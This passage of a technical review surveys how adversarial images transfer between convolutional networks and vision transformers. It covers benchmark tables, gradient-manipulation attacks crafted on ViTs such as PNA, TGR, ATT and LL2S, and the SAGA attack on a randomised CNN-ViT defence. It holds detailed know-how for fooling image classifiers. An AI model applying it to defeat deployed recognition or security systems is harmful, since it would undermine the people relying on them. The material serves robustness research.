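All the benchmark's figures depend on the budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack of this size may succeed by generally damaging the photograph, without exploiting a weakness shared by the surrogate and the victim. They repeated their test at 4/255. The other victim in the table, ConvNeXt-B, is a recent CNN.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B, 16/255 | ViT-B, 16/255 | ConvNeXt-B, 4/255 | ViT-B, 4/255 |
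|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.8% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| MEF | 70.6% | 33.8% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| OPS | 83.4% | 65.0% | 21.8% | 8.2% |

General damage can't depend on the size of the change alone, because PGD had the same budget of 16/255 and fooled ViT-B on only 3.0% of the photographs. The pattern of the change clearly matters, but a pattern that survives random resizing, rotation and noise may well disturb any classifier, and these results do not rule that out.

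Reducing the budget to 4/255 barely weakened the attacks on their own surrogate, where OPS still succeeded on 96.4% of the photographs and MEF on all of them, but OPS fooled ViT-B with only about one photograph in twelve. The gap between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B was wide again. OPS fooled ConvNeXt-B 2.7 times as often as ViT-B, compared with 1.3 times at the larger budget.

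## Whether transfer differs from CNN to transformer and from transformer to CNN

On ImageNet, adversarial images usually transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. With the same attack and perturbation budget, images crafted on a ViT fool ResNet-50 about two to five times as often as images crafted on ResNet-50 fool the ViT. A lack of shared weaknesses therefore can't be the only reason that images crafted on CNNs fool ViTs less often than they fool other CNNs, since it would limit transfer equally in both directions. Images crafted on a ViT still fool a CNN less often than images crafted on a similar CNN do.

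### The first measurements, 2021 to 2023

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested transfer between every pair of seven ImageNet models: three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two BiT models. BiT (Big Transfer) is a ResNet trained first on the larger ImageNet-21K collection and then on ImageNet, like the ViTs. For each pair, they used 1,000 photographs that both models labelled correctly. The attack budget was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16/255. They ran FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack, and reported whichever succeeded most often. The table gives the share of images that the victim mislabelled.

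| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | BiT-50 | BiT-152x4 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16, 512 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 55.3% | 24.4% | 23.8% | 18.8% | 24.7% |
| BiT-50 | 24.7% | – | 24.9% | 9.8% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1% | 28.0% | – | 8.2% | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.0% | 40.8% | 27.4% | – | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 43.7% | 40.0% | 26.9% | 90.9% | – | 64.5% |
| ViT-L/16, 512 px | 28.4% | 34.3% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 43.4% | – |

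Mahmood and colleagues called transfer between ViTs and other models "unexpectedly low". Transfer within a family was far higher, at 86.7% and 89.4% of the photographs between the two ordinary ResNets and about 90% between the two ViTs with 224-pixel inputs. Their summary does not separate the two directions of transfer between families, but their table shows a difference. Adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 for 44.0% of the photographs, compared with 23.8% in the other direction.

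Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found that adversarial images crafted on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while those crafted on ViTs fooled CNNs more often. At large budgets, ViT-crafted images could fool CNNs even more often than CNN-crafted ones did. They used only FGSM, because earlier work had found that single-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones, and tested budgets up to 0.1 (about 25/255). Their measure, the error on adversarial images, includes clean error, which was 21–24% for the plain ViTs and 19–31% for the CNNs. This inflates the results for some CNN victims by a few points relative to the ViTs.

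In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that transfer from ViTs to CNNs "is low in general". They crafted images on seven models and tested them on 18, using a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 5,000 photographs that all seven surrogates labelled correctly. They define the fooling rate as the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim.

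| Attack | ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 2.3% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Shifted copies (TI) | 3.6% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 8.1% |
| Variance tuning (VMI) | 5.3% | 14.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| Momentum (MI) | 6.2% | 21.6% | 27.6% | 15.0% |
| Diverse inputs (DIM) | 7.1% | 36.7% | 43.5% | 31.8% |

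### Low compared with what

Yu and colleagues compare ViT-to-CNN transfer with transfer among CNNs, while Shao and colleagues compare it with transfer from CNNs to ViTs. In Yu and colleagues' data, ResNet-50 images made with PGD fooled DenseNet-121, another CNN with skip connections, on 49.0% of the photographs, and ViT-B/16 images fooled it on 11.4%. ViT-to-CNN transfer is high in their data too when compared with CNN-to-ViT transfer, since ViT-B/16 images fooled ResNet-50 more often than ResNet-50 images fooled ViT-B/16 under every attack in the table.

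The choice of surrogate therefore depends on what the attacker knows. Against Inception-v3, ResNet-50 was the better surrogate under all five attacks, although DIM brought ViT-B/16 fairly close. Against an unknown victim, ViT-B/16 was better. With DIM, images crafted on ViT-B/16 fooled an average of 9.4 of the 18 models, compared with 7.0 for images crafted on ResNet-50. All 18 models were fooled by 5.56% of the ViT images and 0.68% of the ResNet-50 images. Eleven of the 18 models were CNNs or derived from CNNs, so the ViT's advantage was not merely due to a test set made up mostly of transformers.

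The studies disagree more about how often adversarial images transfer than about which direction works better. Using PGD with nearly the same perturbation budget, Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer rates of 7.3% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 and 21.0% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50, two to three times the rates in the later study by Yu and colleagues. Mahmood and colleagues took only ten steps, to avoid fitting the image too closely to the surrogate, whereas Yu and colleagues took 40. The photographs in the later study were probably also harder to attack, because seven models all had to label them correctly.

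A stronger attack does not reverse the ordering in these two studies. In the 2021 experiments, momentum raised the two rates to 23.8% and 43.4%, and FGSM gave 22.2% and 44.0%. The variance-tuning results of Yu and colleagues are less reliable, because variance tuning did worse than plain momentum, contrary to the 2026 benchmark, and fooled ViT-B/16 itself on only 95.1% of the photographs, which suggests poorly chosen settings.

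### Input resolution, model size and pre-training

Raising the transformer's input resolution can remove the difference between the two directions. Mahmood and colleagues tested ViT-L/16 with inputs of 224×224 and 512×512 pixels. With the smaller input, ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 43.7% of the photographs and ResNet-50 fooled it on 18.8%. With the larger input, the rates were 28.4% and 24.7%. ResNet-152 fooled the 512-pixel ViT slightly more often than the ViT fooled it, at 26.6% against 23.2%. One likely reason is that shrinking a 512-pixel image to fit the CNN averages neighbouring pixels and removes part of a fine perturbation. Using the larger input for ViT-L/16 also cut transfer from ViT-B/16 to it from 89.1% to 39.6%, so a mismatch in resolution can matter as much as a difference in architecture.

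Larger models are harder to fool, but size does not explain why ViTs resist attack. In the tests of Yu and colleagues, PGD images from ResNet-50 fooled the small, base and large ViTs on 3.8%, 2.3% and 1.0% of the photographs. DeiT-T/16, a transformer with only about 6 million parameters, mislabelled fewer ResNet-50 images than any of the other three CNNs under all nine attacks. Its errors on clean photographs could only have raised that count. A very large CNN can also match a ViT. In the 2021 table, ResNet-50 images fooled BiT-152x4 on 24.4% of the photographs and ViT-B/16 on 23.8%.

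Pre-training gave the early ViTs far more training images than ordinary ResNets, but extra data alone clearly did not make a CNN behave like a ViT. BiT-50, a CNN, went through the same two stages of training as the ViTs, yet its adversarial images fooled ViT-B/16 on only 9.8% of the photographs, less than half the rate of the ordinary ResNet-50. Images made on ViT-B/16 fooled BiT-50 almost as often as they fooled ResNet-50. The comparison isn't perfect, because BiT differs from an ordinary ResNet in more than its data.

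Pre-training can matter a great deal when the attacker has little data, because a substitute that has learned poor features is of little use even if it shares the victim's architecture. Mahmood and colleagues gave an attacker a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker trained a substitute on labels from the victim, ViT-L/16, and ran the momentum attack on the substitute with perturbations of up to 8/255. A ViT-B/32 substitute without pre-training fooled the victim on 7.6% of the images, compared with 15.6% for VGG-16, a CNN. With pre-training on ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/32 reached 47.0%.

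Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, held both pre-training data and resolution constant. They took a ViT, two ResNets and three models that combine ideas from both families, all pre-trained on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels. They froze the models and trained only a new final layer on each of three smaller datasets. They then ran ten steps of PGD at 4/255 on images that all six models labelled correctly. If $r(s,v)$ is the success rate from surrogate $s$ to victim $v$, their two scores for a model $m$ are

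$$\text{out}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{v \ne m} r(m,v)^2}, \qquad \text{in}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{s \ne m} r(s,m)^2}.$$

The first score measures how well images crafted on model $m$ transfer to the other models, and the second measures how easily images crafted on the other models fool $m$. On CIFAR-100, the normalised scores were 0.88 and 0.30 for the ViT, and averaged 0.59 and 0.96 for the ResNets. The combined models scored in between.

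This is the best evidence that the difference between the two directions of transfer does not come from unequal pre-training data or mismatched inputs. It is less certain how far that difference extends to ImageNet. It was much smaller on STL-10, whose photographs come from ImageNet, than on the two CIFAR datasets, whose 32-pixel images the researchers enlarged sevenfold. The victim models were also unusually fragile, since many failed on every image when the perturbation budget rose to 8/255.

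Which architecture is the better surrogate can depend on the dataset. Mahmood and colleagues paired three ViTs with two small ResNets, at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 the ViT was the better surrogate in all six pairs, but on CIFAR-100 the ResNet was. For example, images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 on 9.0% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, while images made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 on 22.2%. The ResNets had no pre-training and were much less accurate than the ViTs, but the same was true on CIFAR-10, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

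### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks succeed more often in both directions, but the papers introducing them mainly rank attacks, and few publish the matched pairs needed to compare directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, crafted images only on CNNs, at 16/255 in ten steps. Their table shows how much of the gap between victims remains under stronger attacks, with success measured as the share of all adversarial images that fool the victim.

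| Attack | Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 67.5% | 20.4% | 60.6% | 17.2% |
| MuMoDIG | 74.0% | 30.7% | 79.2% | 21.9% |
| PGN | 85.6% | 50.7% | 85.2% | 47.7% |
| AFA | 89.9% | 56.7% | 89.5% | 48.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' attack, AFA, searches for images around which both the loss and its gradient are stable. Even with AFA, images crafted on ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 fooled the other CNN far more often than they fooled ViT-B/16. The success rate against ViT-B/16 was eight points higher with Inception-v3 as the surrogate than with ResNet-50. Inception-v3 had been the weaker surrogate in Yu and colleagues' older PGD experiments, where its images fooled 2.4 of the 18 models on average, against 4.2 for ResNet-50. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compressed representation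 in an image-generating model and reports a 71.3% success rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, 21.8 points above the best competing attack.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) tested transfer in both directions, using an attack called JAD at 16/255 with three CNN and three transformer surrogates. One of the best surrogates was DeiT-B, a transformer. Its images fooled the victim models on 93.58% of the photographs on average, and the transformers among them on 95.28%. Transfer from transformers to CNNs can therefore be very high with a suitable attack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) supports this with a different method, which adjusts a ViT-B surrogate to resemble a "witness" CNN before the attack. Success rose by 45.0% on ResNet-50 and 42.0% on DenseNet-121. The DenseNet-121 result is stronger evidence because the witness was itself a ResNet-50.

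These gains do not show that one direction is inherently easier. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) added one technique to existing attacks and improved transfer from ResNet-50 to all four transformers it tested, and from ViT-B/16 to all 12 victim models, which included both CNNs and transformers. Transfer in either direction depends on the attack, so a low transfer rate under PGD is weak evidence that two architectures have little in common.

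Awad and colleagues make the stronger claim that integrated gradients let the MIG attack transfer between architectures in a way PGD can't. They credit implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function have the same integrated gradients, however their layers are built. But a CNN and a ViT don't compute the same function, so the property doesn't explain transfer between them. MIG does transfer better than PGD, yet in the 2026 benchmark the images it made on ResNet-50 still fooled Inception-v3 about twice as often as they fooled ViT. Awad and colleagues also report that, when source and victim were both undefended, victims correctly labelled an average of 32.88% of MIG images at 16/255. That average doesn't settle the matter, because 21 of the 32 pairs in it consist of two CNNs, while only three go from a CNN to a ViT and seven from a ViT to a CNN.

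### Fine patterns and broad patterns

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions of transfer to the scale of the patterns each architecture uses. A photograph contains broad patterns, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and fine or "high-frequency" ones, such as edges and texture, where brightness changes quickly from pixel to pixel. Shao and colleagues suggest that CNNs rely heavily on fine patterns that help predict the label but mean little to a person, and that ViTs rely on them less.

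To test this, the researchers first crafted a perturbation $\delta$ on each model with 40 steps of PGD. They then used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which splits an image into patterns from broad to fine, kept only one range with a mask $M$, and added the result back to the photograph:

$$x' = x + \text{DCT}^{-1}\big(M \odot \text{DCT}(\delta)\big).$$

The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The hybrid is a ViT that receives features from a ResNet-50 instead of raw image patches.

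| Model | Clean photographs | Broad patterns only | Fine patterns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| Hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |

With broad patterns, ViT-B/16 lost 20 points and ResNet-50 lost 19. With fine patterns, ViT-B/16 lost 42 and ResNet-50 lost 74. Putting convolutional layers in front of the ViT made it almost as vulnerable to fine patterns as the CNN, which suggests that convolution, rather than some other difference between the models, explains the CNN's greater vulnerability. Pictures of the models' early features are consistent with this, since edges and lines are obvious in ResNet-50 and hard to find in ViT-B/16.

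The columns are not directly comparable, because the mask for broad patterns keeps about 2% of the DCT coefficients and the one for fine patterns keeps about 73%. The comparison between models may also be unfair, because each model faced a perturbation crafted on itself. If perturbations crafted on a ViT contain fewer fine patterns, the mask for fine patterns leaves less of the perturbation, and the ViT would look resistant because it faced a weaker attack.

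Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the link from sensitivity to transfer is an assumption. They reason that fine patterns are specific to individual models, so a perturbation crafted on a ViT has to use broader patterns that also affect other models. This would explain why images crafted on CNNs fail on ViTs, where their fine patterns have less effect, and why images crafted on ViTs work on CNNs, which respond to broad patterns about as strongly as ViTs do. A direct test would filter images crafted on one architecture and test them on the other.

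The CIFAR-10 results of Mahmood and colleagues fit this account poorly. If fine patterns made perturbations specific to one model, a hybrid should be a worse surrogate than a pure ViT. But images made with the hybrid fooled ResNet-56 in 26.7% of cases, compared with 13.0% to 18.6% for the three pure ViTs. Fine patterns may transfer well between models that both use convolution. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid's success rate of 11.0% was within the range of the pure ViTs.

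### Patch size and training recipe

Yu and colleagues found that patch size affects transfer more than model size does, especially between ViTs. Transfer was extremely high between ViTs with the same patch size, but they found no pattern in transfer from ViTs to CNNs. Their result therefore explains why adversarial images transfer easily between some ViTs, but not why ViTs and CNNs differ.

In the CIFAR experiments of Mahmood and colleagues, larger patches widened the difference between the two directions. The experiments compared ViT-B with 32-pixel patches (ViT-B/32) and 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16) against two BiT models and two small ResNets, on both datasets. In all eight comparisons, images made with ViT-B/32 fooled the CNN more often than images made with ViT-B/16, and the CNN's images fooled ViT-B/32 less often than ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, for example, ViT-B/32's images fooled BiT-50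 on 60.8% of the photographs, against 43.4% for ViT-B/16's. BiT-50's images fooled ViT-B/32 on 4.5% and ViT-B/16 on 10.9%. The experiments used enlarged small photographs and only two patch sizes, so the pattern may not hold on ImageNet, where Yu and colleagues worked.

Training recipes are harder to separate from architecture, because most studies download models already trained with the recipe that suits each one best. Shao and colleagues did so deliberately, arguing that a single shared recipe could favour some models. In their tests, ViT-B/16 scored 48.9% under a direct PGD attack with a tiny budget of 0.001 (about 0.25/255), and 63.4% when trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly. This 14.5-point gain is larger than the 13.5-point gap between the original ViT-B/16 and SEResNet50, a CNN that scored 35.4%. However,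 the attack used the model's own gradients, and a model can become more robust to such attacks without becoming harder to fool with transferred images.

DeiT-B/16 has the same basic design as ViT-B/16 but was trained only on ImageNet, with a recipe built around data augmentation. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled the two models at almost the same rate, 2.4% and 2.3% under PGD and 7.1% for both under DIM. The rates were within about two percentage points of each other under all nine attacks. This similarity, despite the different training data and recipes, suggests that the architecture explains the models' resistance to adversarial images from CNNs.

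Knowing that both models are transformers is not enough to predict how well adversarial images transfer between them. PGD images crafted on ViT-B/16 fooled the Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows, on 14.0% of the photographs and the CNN VGG-16 on 17.0%. DIM images crafted on the same model fooled Swin more often than VGG-16, on 53.4% and 38.8% of the photographs respectively.

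### Combining a CNN and a ViT as a defence

If an image that fools a CNN seldom fools a ViT, a defender could use both. Mahmood and colleagues paired the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 with BiT-152x4 and let the system pick one at random for each image. Clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 85%, the level of either model alone. On paper the pair looked safe even against an attacker who has the weights. An attack on the ViT succeeds every time against the ViT but only 26.3% of the time against BiT, so the average is

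$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100\% + 26.3\%) = 63.15\%,$$

which leaves the defender with 36.85% of the images correct.

The calculation assumes that the attacker uses one model's gradient and ignores the other's. To show the flaw, the researchers designed the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), which blends the two at every step:

$$x'_{k+1} = x'_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(w_c \nabla L_c + w_v\, \phi \odot \nabla L_v\big).$$

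Here $L_c$ and $L_v$ are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, $w_c$ and $w_v$ are weights that the attacker chooses, and $\phi$ is a map of how strongly the ViT attends to each part of the photograph. With equal weights, the CNN's gradient dominated, so BiT labelled 0.2% of the images correctly but the ViT still labelled 56.7% correctly. With weights of 0.99 on the ViT and 0.01 on BiT, the ViT labelled 13.3% correctly and BiT 12.0%. That is an attack success rate of about 87% on ImageNet at roughly 16/255, although the paper's main text gives 91.8%.

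Attacks were much less successful without the weights. The RayS attack, which adjusts the image using only the system's outputs, was allowed 10,000 queries per photograph. The pair raised robust accuracy against it by 32.1 points on ImageNet and 66.5 points on CIFAR-10. In another CIFAR-10 test, the attacker labelled the whole training set by querying the system and trained a ViT-B/32 surrogate on it. The pair still labelled 57% of the resulting images correctly at 8/255, 26.2 points more than a single model. Some of the gain against RayS may come from the random choice rather than the mix of architectures, since inconsistent outputs for the same image mislead a search that relies on them.

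The protection against black-box attacks also depends on transfer staying low. Based on the OPS results in the 2026 benchmark, a system that chose at random between Inception-v3 and ViT would fail on about 95% of the images crafted on ResNet-50 at 16/255, even though the attacker had no access to either model's weights and sent no queries. An attacker can also run a blended attack on a public CNN and a public ViT, then send the resulting images to the private pair. Neither of the 2021 black-box tests covers this threat.

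## Crafting the image on a vision transformer

Momentum, random resizing and the other techniques developed for CNNs also work on a ViT, since they need only the model's gradient. But the gradient passes through different layers in a ViT than in a CNN, and since 2021 researchers have designed attacks that change how it passes through them. When the images are crafted on the same ViT, the most successful of these attacks fools ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 almost twice as often as the plain momentum attack, though one general-purpose attack comes within nine percentage points of its success rate.

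### The gradient's path to the pixels

Each block of a ViT (ViT-B has 12) updates the class vector and the patch vectors, together called tokens, first by self-attention and then by a small ordinary network, the MLP. If the rows of $Z$ are the tokens, and LN rescales each token to a standard range,

$$U = Z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = U + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(U)).$$

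The attack program computes how the pixels affect the loss by working backwards from the last block's class token. At each plus sign, one copy of the gradient skips the stage and another passes through it. Only attention carries the gradient from one token to another, since the MLP processes each token separately, so the gradient must pass through attention at least once to reach the pixels. Finally, the patch embedding, a single matrix that all patches share, converts each patch token's gradient into gradients for that patch's pixel values.

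There are two ways through attention. One attention head computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{ZW^Q (ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Z' = A\,ZW^V,$$

where $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the head compares. Each row of $A$ holds the weights with which one token mixes information from all the tokens. A small change $dZ$ in the tokens changes the output by

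$$dZ' = A\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dA)\,ZW^V.$$

The term with $dZ$ covers changes in what the tokens contribute, and the term with $dA$ covers changes in how much weight each token gets.

Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two patches that contribute 5 and 1, for an output of 4.2. A perturbation raises the first patch's contribution and its attention score (the input to the softmax) by 0.1 each. The larger contribution adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the output. The higher score moves about 0.016 of the weight from the second patch to the first, which adds 0.016 × (5 − 1) = 0.064. An ordinary attack takes both effects into account.

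### Skipping the attention gradient and dropping patches

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, proposed the Pay No Attention attack (PNA), which ignores the attention weights' share of the gradient by setting $dA$ to zero. In the example, it would keep the 0.08 and discard the 0.064. The model still computes its predictions the same way, and only the backward calculation changes. The researchers divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups and ran I-FGSM with every combination of groups skipped. The average success rate on other transformers was lowest, at 29.92%, when the attack used all the attention gradients and highest, at 42.47%, when it used none.

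They give two reasons for the improvement. Attention weights may depend heavily on the individual model, and skipping their gradient makes the attack treat patches more independently. Earlier work found that perturbations transfer less well when their effect depends on interactions between distant parts of the image.

The second part of their method, PatchOut, perturbs only a random subset of patches at each step, usually 130 of 196. The finished image contains the accumulated changes to all of them. With a mask $M$ that is 1 on the selected patches and 0 elsewhere, the attack solves

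$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(s(x + M \odot \delta), y\big) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2.$$

The last term rewards large perturbations. Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, 2,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows the share of adversarial images mislabelled, averaged separately over seven other transformers and four undefended CNNs, including Inception-v3.

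| Added to I-FGSM | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.97% | 10.63% |
| PatchOut | 34.92% | 12.55% |
| Size term | 37.79% | 16.55% |
| PNA | 42.47% | 18.75% |
| PatchOut and size term | 48.82% | 24.55% |
| PNA and size term | 49.69% | 22.36% |
| All three | 59.15% | 36.23% |

PNA gave the largest single gain, but the size term, which is not specific to transformers, gained almost three quarters as much on the CNNs. The size term and PatchOut also gained more together than their separate gains would suggest, probably because a patch gets no loss gradient in the steps where PatchOut omits it. On average, a patch is included in 6.6 of the ten steps, so without the size term its pixel values could change by only about 10.6 of the permitted 16. The size term keeps pushing the omitted patches in the direction they have already moved.

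In a separate test, momentum alone reached 35.63% on the four CNNs, about as much as PNA, PatchOut and the size term together. Adding all three to momentum raised the rate to 48.79%.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by changing the forward calculation instead. Its attack, FPR, multiplies the entries of some attention maps by random numbers and applies a second softmax. The derivative of a softmax output $a$ with respect to its own input is $a(1-a)$, which is close to zero when $a$ is near 0 or 1. Large random factors push the outputs towards those extremes, which weakens the gradient through the attention weights. PNA has a similar effect, but FPR weakens the gradient by a different random amount in each row. FPR also blends each block's output with its outputs from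 earlier attack steps.

### Using every block as a classifier

When Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, crafted images on three versions of DeiT, the largest version transferred no better to ResNet-152 than the smallest, although it had 17 times as many parameters. They asked whether the features of ViTs were weak or the attack was. An ordinary attack uses only the last block's class token, but every block produces one. The researchers passed each of these tokens through the model's final classifier, which turned a model with $n$ blocks into $n$ classifiers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and attacked them together:

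$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} L(s_k(x'), y).$$

Training aligns only the last class token with the final classifier, which weakens this "self-ensemble". In DeiT, the classifiers built on the first six blocks had almost zero accuracy. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small refinement module after each block. Each module arranges the patch tokens in a 14×14 grid, applies a convolutional block, averages the result and adds it to an adjusted class token. They froze the original model and trained only these modules, for one pass over the ImageNet training set.

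The next table gives results for images crafted on DeiT-B, the largest version of DeiT, in ten steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255. An attack succeeds if it changes the target model's prediction. The attacks were tested on 5,000 photographs that ResNet-50 and a small ViT both labelled correctly.

| Attack on DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 44.66% | 52.14% | 57.48% |
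| Momentum, self-ensemble | 54.30% | 63.32% | 70.42% |
| Momentum, self-ensemble with refinement | 70.18% | 79.12% | 81.28% |

Naseer and colleagues conclude that the poor transfer they had observed was "only due to the sub-optimal attack procedures". The self-ensemble supports this, since it uses the pre-trained model unchanged and still gains about ten points on the CNNs. Refinement is weaker evidence because it adds modules with convolutions to the surrogate, so part of the gradient passes through the same kind of layer as in the victim CNNs. Refinement added about 16 points on each of the study's four CNNs and 11 on ViT-L. The larger gain on the CNNs is consistent with the convolutions helping, although the extra training could also explain the gain.

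The self-ensemble does not suit every transformer, because some designs add the class token only in the last layers or have none. In tests by Wei and colleagues with four surrogates, the unrefined self-ensemble fooled Inception-v3 on an average of 18.40% of the photographs, compared with 17.88% for plain I-FGSM.

### Damping extreme gradients

Token gradient regularisation (TGR) reduces the influence of tokens with unusually large or small gradients. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, assumed that these extreme gradients reflect unstable features of one model. They found that during a momentum attack, the variance of the gradients inside ViT-B/16 grew from 7.5 in the deepest third of the network to 70.9 in the shallowest.

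During the backward pass, TGR multiplies the gradients of the attention map and the MLP in every block by 0.25, and those of the queries, keys and values (the products of $Z$ with $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$) by 0.75. It then sets the highest and lowest token gradients in each channel to zero. In the attention map, where each entry links two tokens, it sets the whole row and column of each extreme entry to zero.

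TGR lowered the average variance from 38.7 to 4.4, while VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over neighbouring images, lowered it to 19.1. This fourfold difference had little effect on transfer. TGR's success rate was 47.5% on Inception-v3 and 37.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 43.1% and 37.9% for VMI-FGSM.

Deleting a large gradient may discard useful information, since the token could cover an important part of the object. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, therefore shrink the largest gradients instead. Their 2024 method, adaptive token tuning (ATT), multiplies them in block $l$ by

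$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the token gradients in that block and $\Phi_{l+1}$ the variance in the next deeper one. The factor is smaller where the variance has grown. At the published settings of $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, however, the adaptive part hardly matters. If the variance is four times as large as in the deeper block, the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.5. Ming and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ smoothed the variance more but did not always improve transfer, and they acknowledge that the link between the two lacks theoretical support.

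ATT also blocks the attention gradient in the deeper blocks and weakens it in the shallower ones. It drops patches less randomly than PatchOut, tending to drop those it estimates matter less to the prediction, and drops more of them as the attack proceeds. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the gradient changes alone gave an average success rate of 49.8% on four undefended CNNs, against 42.7% for TGR. Adding random patch dropping raised ATT's rate to 51.7%, and using guided dropping instead raised it to 54.1%. Part of ATT's lead over TGR may come from tuning, since Ming and colleagues adjusted the scaling factors for each surrogate, while TGR used one set throughout.

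The choice of transformer mattered at least as much as the choice between these two attacks. TGR images crafted on PiT-B, a transformer with pooling layers, fooled Inception-v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those crafted on ViT-B/16. For ATT, the figures were 80.4% and 53.3%.

### Exploiting redundancy

A ViT can lose some of its attention weights or neurons without becoming much less accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, used this spare capacity to vary the surrogate during the attack. Their method, LL2S, chooses among several operations for each block:

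- It resets a random share of the attention scores to zero. Up to a share of about 40%, the attack remained just as effective on the ViT itself.
- It swaps attention maps between heads.
- It adds some tokens from the unperturbed photograph.
- It averages several copies of the MLP, each with different neurons switched off.

LL2S learns during the attack which operations raise the loss most in which block, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly.

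LL2S also adds "robust tokens", extra input vectors trained to lower the loss on perturbed images while the model's own weights stay fixed. This is a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. With 400 tokens learned separately for each photograph, the average success rate of the momentum attack rose from 54.09% to 68.33%. A single set of 400 for all photographs gave 69.76%, but sets of 100 or fewer made the attack worse. The full method reached 86.9%. Much of LL2S's advantage could therefore come from a partly robust surrogate rather than from redundancy. All these averages cover eight models, including the surrogate, so they slightly overstate transfer.

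### Results in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran ten of these ViT-specific attacks under the same conditions as their ResNet-50 tests, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The figures cover two CNNs and the Swin transformer, and again include clean error.

| Attack on ViT | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 24.6% | 56.2% | 8.4% |
| FDAP | 40.4% | 49.8% | 51.1% |
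| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3% | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| Self-ensemble with refinement | 48.9% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| SAPR | 49.2% | 59.1% | 68.1% |
| VDC | 51.6% | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| FPR | 56.6% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| TGR | 57.9% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| ATT | 61.1% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| LL2S | 76.8% | 79.1% | 92.7% |

SAPR shuffles the tokens before each attention layer, VDC adds extra routes for gradients from deeper blocks, and FDAP makes the features in the middle layers more alike. ATA, which concentrates on the regions that receive the most attention, beat PNA with PatchOut on Inception-v3 but fooled ResNet-50 only half as often, so results on a single victim can be misleading. The self-ensemble row is not strictly comparable with the others, because that attack used its own trained surrogate.

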